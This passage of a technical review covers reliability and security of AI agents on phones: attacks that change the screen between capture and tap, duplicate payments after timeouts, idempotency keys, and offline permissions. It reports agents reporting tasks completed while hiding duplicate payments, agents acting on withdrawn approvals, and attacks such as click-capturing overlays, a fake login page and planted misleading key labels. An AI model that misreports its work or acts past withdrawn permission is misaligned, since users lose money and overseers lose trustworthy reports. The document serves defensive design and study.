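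3. It compares the list of open windows with the earlier list and stops the click if a new window has a suspicious word such as "alert" in its title.

Xu tested the check on a Linux desktop with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model. In every trial, something changed about one second after the agent captured the screen.

| Change after the agent looked | Clicks stopped | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
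| Small banner in a corner | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Warning box in the centre | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Window covering the whole screen | 45 of 45 | Area around the target in 30, rest of the screen in 15 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | Area around the target |
| Invisible layer over a web page | 1 of 45 | Unrelated animation on the page |

The check stopped all 180 clicks in the first four rows and added less than 0.1 seconds to each. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. Xu estimates that using a language model to compare the two screens would have added about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the original gap.

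The last row shows that no check based on images can detect an invisible change. The added layer had no colour, so the screen looked the same before and after, but the layer captured the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address. The check stopped one click, but only by coincidence. Xu proposes a fourth layer of defence that would compare the underlying structure of the web page, but did not build it.

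The 180 out of 180 result also makes the check look somewhat more useful than it is. Without the check, the corner banner and the warning box redirected no clicks. In the banner trials, the agent would have hit its intended button anyway, so stopping it prevented no harm. The hidden window is a better test because it captured all 45 clicks without the check. It captured a smaller share of other models' clicks, 57.8 per cent for GPT-4o and none for Qwen3.6-plus, but only because Xu had placed it where Claude tends to click.

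False alarms need more testing too. Thirty trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent, and even a rate of 2 per cent per step would interrupt about 45 per cent of 30-step tasks. A phone screen full of videos, rotating advertisements and arriving notifications also changes much more than Xu's desktop, so the thresholds would need to be recalibrated for phones.

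### Watching the structure of the page

Jiang and colleagues built a similar check for agents that operate a web browser, but it tracks page elements instead of comparing images. While the model is thinking, the browser records any element that appears, disappears, or changes its text or size. If the browser has recorded no changes when the model finishes, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels the click and alerts the user.

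The first experiment tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real sites. Seven agents went wrong in all 14 cases. The other three name the page element they want to click instead of giving its position, which protected them when the layout shifted. If the named element had gone, the click usually failed instead of landing on something else. But they still went wrong when a price changed or a one-time code expired, because the named button was still there and only its meaning or validity had changed.

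The check was then added to one of the agents that had failed everywhere, and that agent ran each of the 14 cases ten times. It went wrong in every case without the check and never with it. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. This is as expected, since the model cannot see what happened after its image was captured, however careful it is.

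These figures count misdirected actions, not completed tasks, so a check that cancelled every click would score just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless advertisement refreshes can trigger their check. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

This defence leaves about 0.13 seconds between the agent's final look at the screen and its click. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly hit so short an interval, because the model's thinking time varies with hardware and network delays. Qian and colleagues' timings weaken this argument a little, since the average gap of one Android agent, mobiagent, varied by less than a tenth of a second across three tasks. Even so, the defence shrinks the attacker's window from five seconds to a small fraction of a second.

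### What a phone's operating system would have to provide

Xu's check needs a fresh screenshot, a list of open windows and the position of the planned click. An agent on a phone already knows the position, but it is harder to get a screenshot and window list that it can trust. Some apps mark pages as secure to block screenshots, so the agent cannot make the comparison there. The fresh screenshot must also reach the agent by a route that other apps cannot alter. If it passes through the same shared file as the first one, an attacker can alter both.

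The agent also needs a reliable way to learn from Android which app is in front. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the app in front before and after each action, and capturing the screen again if the app is not the expected one. They add that Android currently gives agents no method of verifying a screen that is safe from faking by a hostile app. In one of their tests, a malicious app covered WeChat with a copy of its login page. Each of the five agents typed the user's password into the copy in all 20 of its trials. Capturing the screen again would not have helped, because the copy was already there when the agents first looked, and the two images would have matched.

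The most useful addition would be a tap that happens only if the screen meets a stated condition. Jiang and colleagues propose that a browser should accept an action together with a description of what the agent expects to find, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would act only if the description still matched, and otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again. On a phone, the agent could ask the system to tap "Send" only if the messaging app was in front and the button was still at the expected position. The system would check and tap in a single step, so nobody could change the screen in between.

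They also propose that the browser briefly block changes to one part of the page while the action takes place. This would be harder to justify on a phone, where a frozen screen might delay an emergency call. Freezing only the button and its surroundings would be less disruptive.

Running the app in a separate virtual window, as Gemini does, may keep a call or notification from appearing under the agent's tap. This protection is incomplete, since Zou and colleagues got a false message onto the hidden display that Doubao uses. A structured tool call does not depend on screen position, so a request to pay a named plumber cannot become a different payment because a window moved.

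### How agents cope with interruptions they can see

A check before the tap only cancels the action. The agent then has to look at the changed screen and return to the task. Three sets of tests with interruptions suggest that agents often fail to do this. In all three, the agent usually sees the interruption in its next image, so the tests measure recovery from a visible change, not the chance of a stray tap.

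In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 152 tasks in eight widely used Android apps and interrupted the models with permission requests, low-battery warnings, crashes and update prompts. Network alerts, such as a lost Wi-Fi connection, made up 42.8 per cent of the interruptions. The success rate fell by about 17.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 80 to 68 per cent, and AgentCPM-GUI, a small model designed for use on a phone, dropped from 60 to 27 per cent.

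Much of the agents' success came from pressing "Close" to dismiss interruptions. When the researchers removed that option, so that an agent had to install an update, for example, and then return to its task, performance fell sharply. AgentCPM-GUI's completion rate on tasks it could normally do dropped from 82 per cent to 9 per cent.

An agent's record of its own actions can be out of date, as can its image of the screen. In one failure, the app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o noticed the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed "search" without retyping the term. Its record of earlier steps showed that it had already entered the term, although the crash had erased it.

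In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 236 tasks in their AnTrap benchmark. Unexpected windows and jumps to other apps reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 74.2 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 65.3 to 55.1 per cent, while human success stayed at 94.1 per cent. In another test, which is closer to the stale-screen problem, the researchers replaced one of the agent's images with a false or outdated one. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 72.9 to 60.2 per cent.

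Gan and colleagues also trained a model in an environment with such interruptions. Training largely fixed problems that lasted a single step, such as pop-ups and misplaced taps, but not longer ones, such as a screen that stops responding. An agent on a weak connection will encounter many of these longer problems.

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest fall. It added 24 kinds of disturbance to an existing set of 116 Android tasks, and the success rates of eight open-source agents fell by 13 to 36 percentage points overall. Message notifications cut the average success rate of six of the models from 73 to 13 per cent. That number rests on very few tasks, since every result behind it is a multiple of 20 per cent. It is evidence that notifications are a serious problem, but not a reliable measure of how serious.

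Liu and colleagues examined the failed runs and found that some agents treated a pop-up as part of the task and followed its links until they ran out of steps. Others closed it correctly but then lost track of the task. When the layout changed, agents kept tapping the old position, in extreme cases dozens of times.

These failures became less common when the same model answered four questions before each action, including whether the last action had worked and whether the current screen still belonged to the task. For one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Answering the questions takes time, so the agent should capture the screen again afterwards. Otherwise, the check will lengthen the gap between capturing the screen and acting on it.

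Delayed and lost taps did the least damage in these tests. When a tap had no visible effect, the agents usually just tapped again, which hid most of the faults. Repeating a tap that opens a menu is harmless, but repeating a tap on "Pay" because the bank's reply is slow may pay the invoice twice.

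## Requests whose outcome is unknown

Structured tool calls prevent stray taps, but an agent that uses them can still pay an invoice twice. The invoice assistant sends its payment request just before the train enters the tunnel, and no reply comes. The app stops waiting after 30 seconds, a limit the developer chose, and records a timeout. The agent or the user then has to decide whether to send the payment again.

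### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. Three different histories fit it:

- The network lost the request, so no payment will happen.
- The payment went through, and the network lost the reply.
- The request is still on its way, perhaps in a queue at the payment company, and the payment will go through later.

A request's outcome is unknown when a timeout or error leaves the client unable to tell whether a write took effect. If an app treats a timed-out payment as failed and sends it again, the recipient is paid twice if the first request goes through, while an app that assumes the payment succeeded leaves the recipient unpaid if it did not.

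The outcome of a request can also be unknown after an error message. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the online payment processor Stripe, tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined after a 500 error, which reports a server fault. The operation may have taken effect before the fault occurred.

The natural response is a read-back, a query made after a write to see whether it took effect. If the network lost only the reply, a read-back shows the invoice as paid and the app can stop.

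Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested an agent running on Google's small model Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had to record an invoice in a simulated system that lost replies, showed updates late and sometimes saved only part of a record. At the highest fault level, it repeated an action in 76 per cent of 25 runs when it simply retried, and in 20 per cent when a wrapper around its tools checked the result before retrying and labelled each action so that the system could recognise repeats. Nearly every run ended with the invoice correctly recorded, so a test of the final record alone would have missed the difference. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a check cannot help when the data it reads is out of date, which may explain the remaining duplicates.

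### How a careful app pays twice

A read-back fails when the request is still on its way. In the timeline below, the maker's gateway immediately approves the payment and forwards it to the payment company, where it waits in a queue. The right-hand column shows the same events when both requests carry the same idempotency key, a label that ensures the server carries out a write at most once, however often it arrives.

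| Seconds | No key | Same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The phone sends the payment, which joins the queue | The phone sends the payment with key K, which joins the queue |
| 30 | The app records a timeout | The app records a timeout |
| 35 | The app asks whether the invoice is paid, and the answer is no | The app asks whether the invoice is paid, and the answer is no |
| 40 | The app sends the payment again, and the plumber receives 120 euros | The app sends the payment again with K. The plumber receives 120 euros, and the payment company stores the result under K |
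| 90 | The first request leaves the queue, and the plumber receives another 120 euros | The first request leaves the queue. The payment company finds K in its records and moves no money |
| Total paid | 240 euros | 120 euros |

The app in the middle column sensibly waited and checked that the invoice was unpaid before trying again. The gateway's own check did not help either, because the invoice was still unpaid at 40 seconds and the first request had already passed the check at the start.

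The key also works if the first request goes through before the retry, because the payment company answers the retry with the stored result and the app learns that the invoice is paid. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard (Jena and Dalal, 2025), recommends that the server return a conflict error if the first request is still being processed. Stripe recommends that the app wait after such an error and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

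If two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, the server may find no record of the key for either and carry out both. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that prevents this by storing the key and making the change in one database transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. The second copy has to wait until the first has finished. If the first succeeds, the second gets the first copy's receipt. If the first fails without storing the key or making the change, the second may go ahead.

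A single transaction cannot cover both the app maker's database and the payment company's. The gateway therefore has to forward the phone's key or derive another key from it that is the same every time. If the gateway generated a new key each time it contacted the payment company, the phone's key would give no protection beyond the gateway.

### Why checking cannot guarantee a single payment

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that even a better model cannot guarantee that it will avoid a second payment by checking first if the write has no idempotency key, unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect.

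The proof compares a world in which the request never arrives with one in which it takes effect δ seconds after the timeout. The agent can act only on what it observes, and at first it observes the same things in both worlds, a timeout and then an unpaid invoice.

If the request never arrives, the agent can complete the task only by sending the payment again. Let T be the time within which it always does so, and let λ be the delay before a completed payment shows up in a read-back. If the request instead arrives late, and δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen nothing to distinguish this case from the first by the time it would resend. It therefore resends the payment, and the late request then makes a second one. In the timeline above, the agent resends 10 seconds after the timeout, the read-back has no lag, and the original request arrives 60 seconds after the timeout.

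The proof leaves the agent two options. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, after which an empty read-back is conclusive. Otherwise, the agent can give up on always completing the task and either leave the outcome unresolved or ask a person.

Li also shows that reusing the same key on every attempt solves the problem, if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until a reply arrives. The payment happens at most once because every copy carries the same key, including copies that arrive late or that the network delivers twice, and at least once because the agent does not stop until the service confirms it.

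Real services do not always meet these assumptions. When an operation ends in a 500 error, Stripe stores that error and returns it for every retry with the same key. The key still prevents a second payment, but retrying will never show whether the first one happened. Stripe tells developers to look up the payment or wait for Stripe's notifications.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) combines the two results into one rule. A retry is justified if a valid key prevents a second effect, or if there is proof that the original attempt has had no effect and cannot have one later. An empty read-back alone does not prove this, because the payment may still be pending. A read-back that can also return "in progress" is much more useful, and the maker's gateway can offer one if it logs each payment before forwarding it.

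### How agents behaved in LIMBO

Li also built LIMBO, a test environment of six simulated services for posting on social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as charging several customers and notifying the finance team. The environment injected one of twelve faults at a chosen write operation, and afterwards a program compared the actual effects with those the task required. The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most ran in a simple test program, and some in three commercial or widely available agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

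When a reply was lost, the six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models, read back before acting and duplicated the write in 0.5 per cent of episodes. The two weaker models in the same comparison duplicated it in 18 per cent.

When the request was still on its way, checking misled the frontier models, and they duplicated the write in 56 per cent of episodes, ranging from 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 per cent for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, they produced duplicates in 74 per cent of episodes. Checking could not have prevented these duplicates, because the agent received a normal success message and had no reason to check. Only a key on the first request helps when the network delivers it twice.

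The agent program made little difference. With the same models, the duplicate rate was between 26 and 30 per cent in all four programs.

In the standard version of LIMBO, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that could cause duplicates accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that all 11 did, and repeated the tests with four models, one of them weak. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent, because agents attached keys in 98 per cent of episodes without being told to. The table shows the duplicate rate for each fault.

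| What went wrong | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The server reported an error after completing the write | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| The server completed half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents caused the remaining duplicates by omitting the key or changing it. In the tests of late requests, 432 retries reused the original key, and none of them produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68 per cent of them produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the write happened twice.

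Users would seldom have learned of a duplicate from the agent. In 90 per cent of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. The invoice assistant should therefore show the user any second payment it finds in the server's records.

Every task also ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once, which a phone user may not give. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate of six models rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that a read-back could resolve, and from 58 to 71 per cent for late requests.

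These figures do not show how often a phone would pay twice, because the services were simulated, Li chose the delays, and nobody measured how often mobile networks lose replies or hold requests back. The 56 per cent applies only when a request is late. If one payment request in 10,000 were late (an invented figure), agents would duplicate about one payment in 18,000. The two proofs still apply to phones because they do not depend on the device or the network.

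### Why missing read-backs led to fewer duplicates

Some writes in LIMBO had no read-back; one social network, for example, offered no way to list recent posts. Frontier models duplicated those writes in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 per cent for writes with an up-to-date read-back and 31 per cent with a delayed one.

The agents behaved more cautiously when they could not check a request's outcome, asking a simulated human operator for help in 87 per cent of these episodes. When a read-back existed, they nearly always used it and relied on the result, even when that result could not reflect a request still in transit.

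The comparison makes asking for help look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated operator could see every write and always answered truthfully after 15 minutes. The user of the invoice assistant can check only the same app and perhaps a banking app that is equally out of date. The result is still a good reason to present an empty read-back to the model as "no payment recorded yet", which is more accurate than "not paid".

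A protective layer can cause the same false confidence. Li tested a guard, a program between the agent and its tools. The guard checked before any identical retry, added keys where services accepted them, blocked repeats that it could not check, and told the model when an outcome was unknown. It raised the exactly-once success rate of the weakest of the four models from 59 to 76 per cent. This rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task and no write took effect more often than it should.

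For GPT-6 Sol, however, the guard raised the rate of duplicates from late requests from 50 to 71 per cent. The guard's message said that it would check before any retry, and the model became less careful itself, asking the operator for help in 3 per cent of these episodes instead of 12. But the guard's check, like the model's own, could not detect requests in transit. Li suggests that such a layer should attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

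### The cost of waiting

If an empty read-back is conclusive after a long enough wait, an app could wait before retrying. Li tested this with software that held back every identical retry until a set time after the original request, then checked whether the original had taken effect. Late requests always landed after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The percentages are the share of requests that took effect exactly once.

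| Rule | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | no test | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Guard, with keys accepted on every write | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

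Waiting works better than keys if delays are short and the developer knows the maximum delay. When delays were long and variable, even an hour's wait was not enough, because 18 per cent of the late requests took longer. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer.

When the agents chose how long to wait, all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the documented read-back lag, counting from the error. But the lag begins when the request takes effect, and the agents had no way to find out when that would be.

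A server can set the missing time limit by making approvals expire. The approvals described earlier expire after 600 seconds by default. If the gateway enforces that limit by its own clock, a payment request that has not reached it within ten minutes can no longer succeed. A phone that reconnects after 15 minutes and finds no record of the request at the gateway can therefore safely tell the user that the payment did not happen. If the request were waiting at the payment company, the gateway's log would show it as in progress.

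### Retries that nobody asked for

Many programs automatically retry failed requests without involving the model or the user. In LIMBO, Li added a common form of this code, which retried up to three times after a timeout or a server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 per cent because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model could check whether the first request had succeeded.

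iPhones have such code built in. In *Disable URLSession auto retry policy*, an Apple engineer confirms that developers cannot turn off the automatic retries in URLSession, Apple's standard networking code for apps. The engineer adds that equipment along the network may also retry. URLSession limits this to kinds of request that are supposed to be harmless to repeat. It does not resend a POST request, the usual kind for creating something such as a payment, as an Apple engineer told Ido, in *URLSession background fails with timeout and not retrying after that*.

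Not all software has followed this convention. A 2018 report to WebKit, Safari's browser engine, described Safari resending POST requests after a dropped connection, which could post the same comment twice. Nottingham reviewed such behaviour for the IETF and concluded that web applications cannot rely on any type of request arriving only once. Double delivery is therefore a realistic fault to test, although Li's 74 per cent does not measure how common it is.

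With a key, automatic retries become useful. The code can retry after a short pause without calling the model, and any extra copy the network produces has no effect.

### Saving the key before sending

A key protects the payment only if the phone still has the key when it retries. In the running example, the user opens another app in the tunnel and the system ends the assistant's process. If the key was only in memory, the restarted assistant finds an unpaid invoice, creates a new key and pays again.

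Sankaran (2026), in *Reliable AI Agent Architecture for Mobile*, a guide for app developers, recommends saving the tool call and its key before sending anything. For the invoice, this works as follows:

1. The app creates a random key when it shows the user the payment to approve, so two impatient taps on the same button send the same key.
2. When the user approves, the app writes the key, payee, amount and invoice number to lasting storage and marks the payment as "sending".
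3. Once the phone has finished writing, the app sends the request.
4. When the reply arrives, the app saves the result.
5. After a restart, the app looks for payments still marked "sending". It sends each one again exactly as saved, or asks the server about its key.

If the system kills the app between steps 2 and 3, the server has received nothing, and the app can send the payment later. If the steps were reversed, a kill at the same point could leave a payment on its way with no record of its key. An outbox, a persistent list of writes waiting to be sent, applies the same idea to work the user does offline.

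The key has to stay the same across retries of one intended action and change for the next action. Two genuine invoices for 120 euros from the same plumber need two keys. Some designs, such as that of Mansoor and colleagues, compute the key from the details of the action and a rounded time. If the app recomputes such a key for a retry after the rounded time has changed, the server would treat the retry as a new payment. A random key that the app creates once and saves avoids this problem.

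The model should not handle the key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI models a timeout, the service's rules and the original key, and asked for one recovery step. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained a wrong key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the wrong one in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the right key in 39. The wrong key never misled two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but an agent's maker may prefer a small model because it is cheaper or fits on the phone. An attacker who can add text to the model's input could presumably plant such a label. The test used four invented software tasks.

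Keys prevent a second payment, but they alone do not show the user what happened to the first. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (not the Xu who built the check before a click), tested this by crashing an agent's software just after a write had taken effect. With keys and a lasting log but no check after the restart, the software made no duplicates, yet all 100 outcomes stayed unknown. The full system, which also checked the target after a crash, repeated none of 200 writes, while simpler versions repeated 117. It was also about seven times slower than the simplest version, partly because it kept tamper-evident records that a small app may not need. The tests ran on single computers with a simulated service, but this kind of crash happens more often on phones than on most computers because phones can close apps at any time.

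The server's approval rules must also allow legitimate retries. A gateway that accepts each approval only once would reject a retried payment as a replay, and the app might then report a failure even though the payment had gone through. The gateway should first look up the request's idempotency key and return the stored result if it finds one. If the key is new, the gateway should then check whether the approval has expired or already been used.

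### Attackers who control the timing

An attacker who controls the connection can deliberately delay a request. Suppose a café takes payment through the assistant and its owner runs the Wi-Fi. The owner can hold back the customer's encrypted payment request until the app times out and resends it, then let both requests through. The café receives the money twice, even though the owner never read or changed either request.

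Tarreau described this attack in a 2017 discussion on an IETF mailing list. It works on ordinary encrypted connections because the attacker only has to delay the last part of the request and wait for the app to retry or the user to press reload. Another message in the discussion, *New Version Notification for draft-thomson-http-replay-00.txt* (2017), gives the remedy of making the write safe to repeat.

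In *IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues measured how long an attacker can hold back encrypted messages without setting off an alarm. They tested 50 popular smart-home devices, using one ordinary device on the same Wi-Fi network. TLS protects the content of messages but not the network's acknowledgements that they arrived, so the attacker can forge these and make both ends treat the connection as healthy. All 50 devices were vulnerable. The attacker could delay commands to most of them by between several seconds and just under a minute, and some sensor reports by hours. Phones were not tested, and an app with a 30-second timeout would notice the delay sooner, but the attacker in the café wants the app to time out.

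With TLS's optional early data, a returning phone can send its first request before the new connection is fully set up. Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019) warns that an attacker can replay such a request unless the application has its own defence. An idempotency key is one such defence, because the replayed request carries the same key as the original.

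The key does not protect against the phone's user, who can alter the app to create any number of keys. In the shop whose assistant issues refunds, a dishonest customer could request the same refund twice with different keys. The server therefore also needs a rule based on its own records, such as one refund per damaged item. It has to apply this rule in the same transaction as the refund so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass.

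Jena and Dalal warn that an attacker who guesses another customer's key might retrieve the stored result of that customer's request. They recommend using long random keys and looking up results by both the key and something specific to the client, which for the invoice assistant would be the signed-in account. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* also advises against putting personal data, such as email addresses, in keys.

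### Changed payments and expired keys

A retry must repeat the original request exactly. Suppose a payment request times out and the user then corrects the amount from 120 to 102 euros. If the app reuses the old idempotency key and the server compares only keys, the server returns the result of the 120-euro payment, and the app may show 102 euros as paid.

Servers detect an idempotency key reused for a different request by storing a fingerprint of the original request with the key. Under Jena and Dalal's draft, servers should reject a known key that arrives with different content. Stripe has done so since September 2015, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). *When AI Agents Commit* goes further by permanently tying an identifier to its content, even if the first attempt failed.

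Sending the corrected payment immediately under a new idempotency key could result in two payments, because the original 120-euro payment may still go through. Stripe tells developers to first confirm that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running. The assistant should therefore not let the user edit a payment while its outcome is unknown, though it can offer to cancel the payment if the server supports that.

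The same rule is a reason not to let the model regenerate the request for a retry. A model may reword the payment reference from "Invoice 17" to "Invoice no. 17", and the server would reject a legitimate retry. A prompt injection the agent read in the meantime could also change the payee. Resending the saved request prevents both problems.

Services also delete idempotency keys after a set time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the older version of its API and for 30 days in the newer one. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. Once a service has deleted a key, it treats a retry with that key as a new payment. If a request has had no answer after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one and recommends finding out what happened by other means. A phone can easily spend 30 minutes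 without a signal, so the app has to save the time of the first attempt along with the key and stop automatic retries before the service deletes the key.

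## Working offline with queued actions, old permissions and smaller models

Key expiry matters for a payment that the app sent before the signal dropped. The user may also ask for new things during the outage, and an agent without a connection can respond in three ways:

- It can answer from data on the phone, for example by telling the user how much the plumber's invoice is for.
- It can prepare an action for later by adding the payment to the outbox, the lasting list of writes that the app will send when it can.
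- It can complete an action locally, so that the effect is final before the phone contacts any server. For example, it might buy a coffee from the train's refreshment trolley while the trolley's card terminal is offline too.

An answer from local data may be out of date, but it changes nothing outside the phone. A prepared payment moves no money until it reaches the server, which can then decide using current facts. The server cannot refuse the coffee in time, however, because the user will already have drunk it. Such purchases therefore need approval before the phone loses its signal, in a form that the trolley's terminal can check on its own. Offline authority is permission that a server grants while the phone is connected and that the agent uses later without contacting the server. Deleting a photo that exists only on the phone does not need offline authority if the owner is there to approve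 it.

Sankaran (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recommends designing Android agents to query local data offline and queue requests such as "send this later". The agent then tells the user that it will send the request when the phone is back online. Saying "paid" or "sent" would be false until the server confirms the action.

### What the outbox records and what the server checks

As with any payment, the app saves the idempotency key, the payee, the amount and the invoice number (here 17) before it sends anything. An outbox entry should also contain:

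- the time of the user's approval and the time the phone last matched the server
- an expiry time
- what the user saw when approving, here version 3 of the invoice, marked unpaid

The expiry time depends on the action. A payment due on Friday can wait until Friday, but an order for a taxi at the next station is useless after ten minutes. Expiry protects honest users from requests they have forgotten, but it does not protect the server from whoever holds the phone, since that person can change the clock or write any time into the queued entry. The server could not issue a signed approval while the phone was offline, so its only evidence that the user approved the action is the phone's own record. It should therefore ask for separate confirmation of a large payment to a stranger.

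When the signal returns, the app fetches the current state, drops expired entries from its queue, and then sends the rest in order, exactly as it saved them. tianpan.co's *Disconnected Agent Mode*, a practitioner's guide, recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt. The server answers each entry with a result, a refusal or a question for the user.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what a server should check at the moment a change takes effect. For the invoice, the approval must still be in force, and the facts behind it must still hold. Any earlier steps it depends on must have finished, the request must match what the user approved, and nobody may have cancelled the task. One approval must meet all these conditions together. If J stands for an approval and s for a condition, the server needs

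∃J ∀s: J satisfies s.

Checking each condition separately shows only that some approval meets each one, which is weaker than showing that a single approval meets them all. Suppose the user approves a plumber's invoice for 120 euros, and the plumber then raises it to 150. The user approves the new version but withdraws that approval a minute later. If the server checks whether any approval is in force, it finds the first one. If it then checks whether the user ever approved the current version, it finds the second. Both checks pass, but no approval in force covers 150 euros.

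Agent software has had similar flaws. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval had not covered, and in the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. One of those five was in OpenClaw, an agent program that sends commands to paired devices. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), the program delivered queued actions without checking them against the current policy, so a command could still run if the operator had forbidden it after it was queued.

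### When someone else has already paid

Suppose the user shares the invoice account with a partner, who pays the plumber from a laptop while the user's phone is in the tunnel.

| Time | On the phone | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Loses its signal, showing invoice 17 as unpaid | Invoice 17 is unpaid |
| 14:03 | The user approves the payment, and the app saves it with key A | No change |
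| 14:06 | No change | The partner's payment arrives with key B, and the plumber receives 120 euros |
| 14:12 | Reconnects and sends the payment with key A | Refuses, because invoice 17 is paid |
| 14:13 | Shows that the partner paid at 14:06 and removes the entry | No change |

The idempotency key does not help because the server has never seen key A. The checks on the balance, payee and spending limit would also pass. Only a check on the invoice itself stops the second payment, and the server has to make it in the same transaction as the payment, as it does for refunds. If the partner's payment is still in progress at 14:12, the server should report that, and the app should keep its entry until the outcome is known.

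If the plumber had instead corrected the invoice to 102 euros, the server would hold version 4 while the entry referred to version 3. The server should then ask the user to approve the new amount, since nobody has approved a payment of 102 euros. It should not ask about entries whose facts have not changed, because a user who gets a dozen questions on leaving the tunnel is likely to approve them all without reading them.

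### Why a revocation does not reach an offline phone

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a legal and economic analysis of AI agents, argues that revocation should cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions.

 

A server can end a phone's session and then refuse every queued entry the phone sends, but it cannot stop actions the phone completes on its own while offline.

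Some protections for a lost phone work while it is offline, but others wait until it reconnects. Apple's *iCloud User Guide* says that a remote erase of an offline device begins the next time it is online. The iOS 14 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says that marking a phone as lost removes bank cards even if the phone is offline, but removes Express Transit cards only when it next goes online. A likely reason is that a bank can refuse a card centrally, while a transit gate may accept one without contacting anyone.

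An offline phone can't receive notice that a permission has been withdrawn. If an employer cancels an employee's right to buy travel, the assistant on the employee's offline phone still has the old permission. An emergency stop fails in the same way. If the maker discovers that hidden text on menus can make the assistant overpay, it can switch off purchases on every connected phone, but assistants on offline phones can still buy things. A thief can also make a permission last longer by keeping the phone in airplane mode.

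A better model would not stop an agent from acting on old permissions. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 office-style tasks and, while they worked, withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. With no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid permission in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived with the result of an earlier step, those numbers fell to 1 and 0. The agents used simulated services and stayed connected throughout, whereas an offline phone cannot receive a notice.

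### Limits that work without a message

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revoking permissions that agents pass on offline as a largely unsolved problem, and recommends limiting in advance how often an agent can use them. The main alternatives are making the permissions short-lived or tying them to one device.

A permission with a short lifetime expires without anybody contacting the phone. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound for a single-use permission that one service issues and another accepts. If the permission lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, nobody can use it later than τ + 2ε after it was issued. The bound depends on the clock of whoever accepts the permission. The trolley's terminal can enforce it, but an app that checks the phone's clock cannot, because the holder can set that clock back.

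A permission's lifetime limits how long it can be misused, but *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the damage also depends on how fast the agent acts. An agent that makes ten 20-euro purchases a minute could spend 12,000 euros on a permission that lasts an hour. If the permission covers only five of these purchases, the agent can spend at most 100 euros, however fast it works. Shortening the lifetime to a few minutes would also reduce the loss, but the permission would then expire in the tunnel, where the user needs it.

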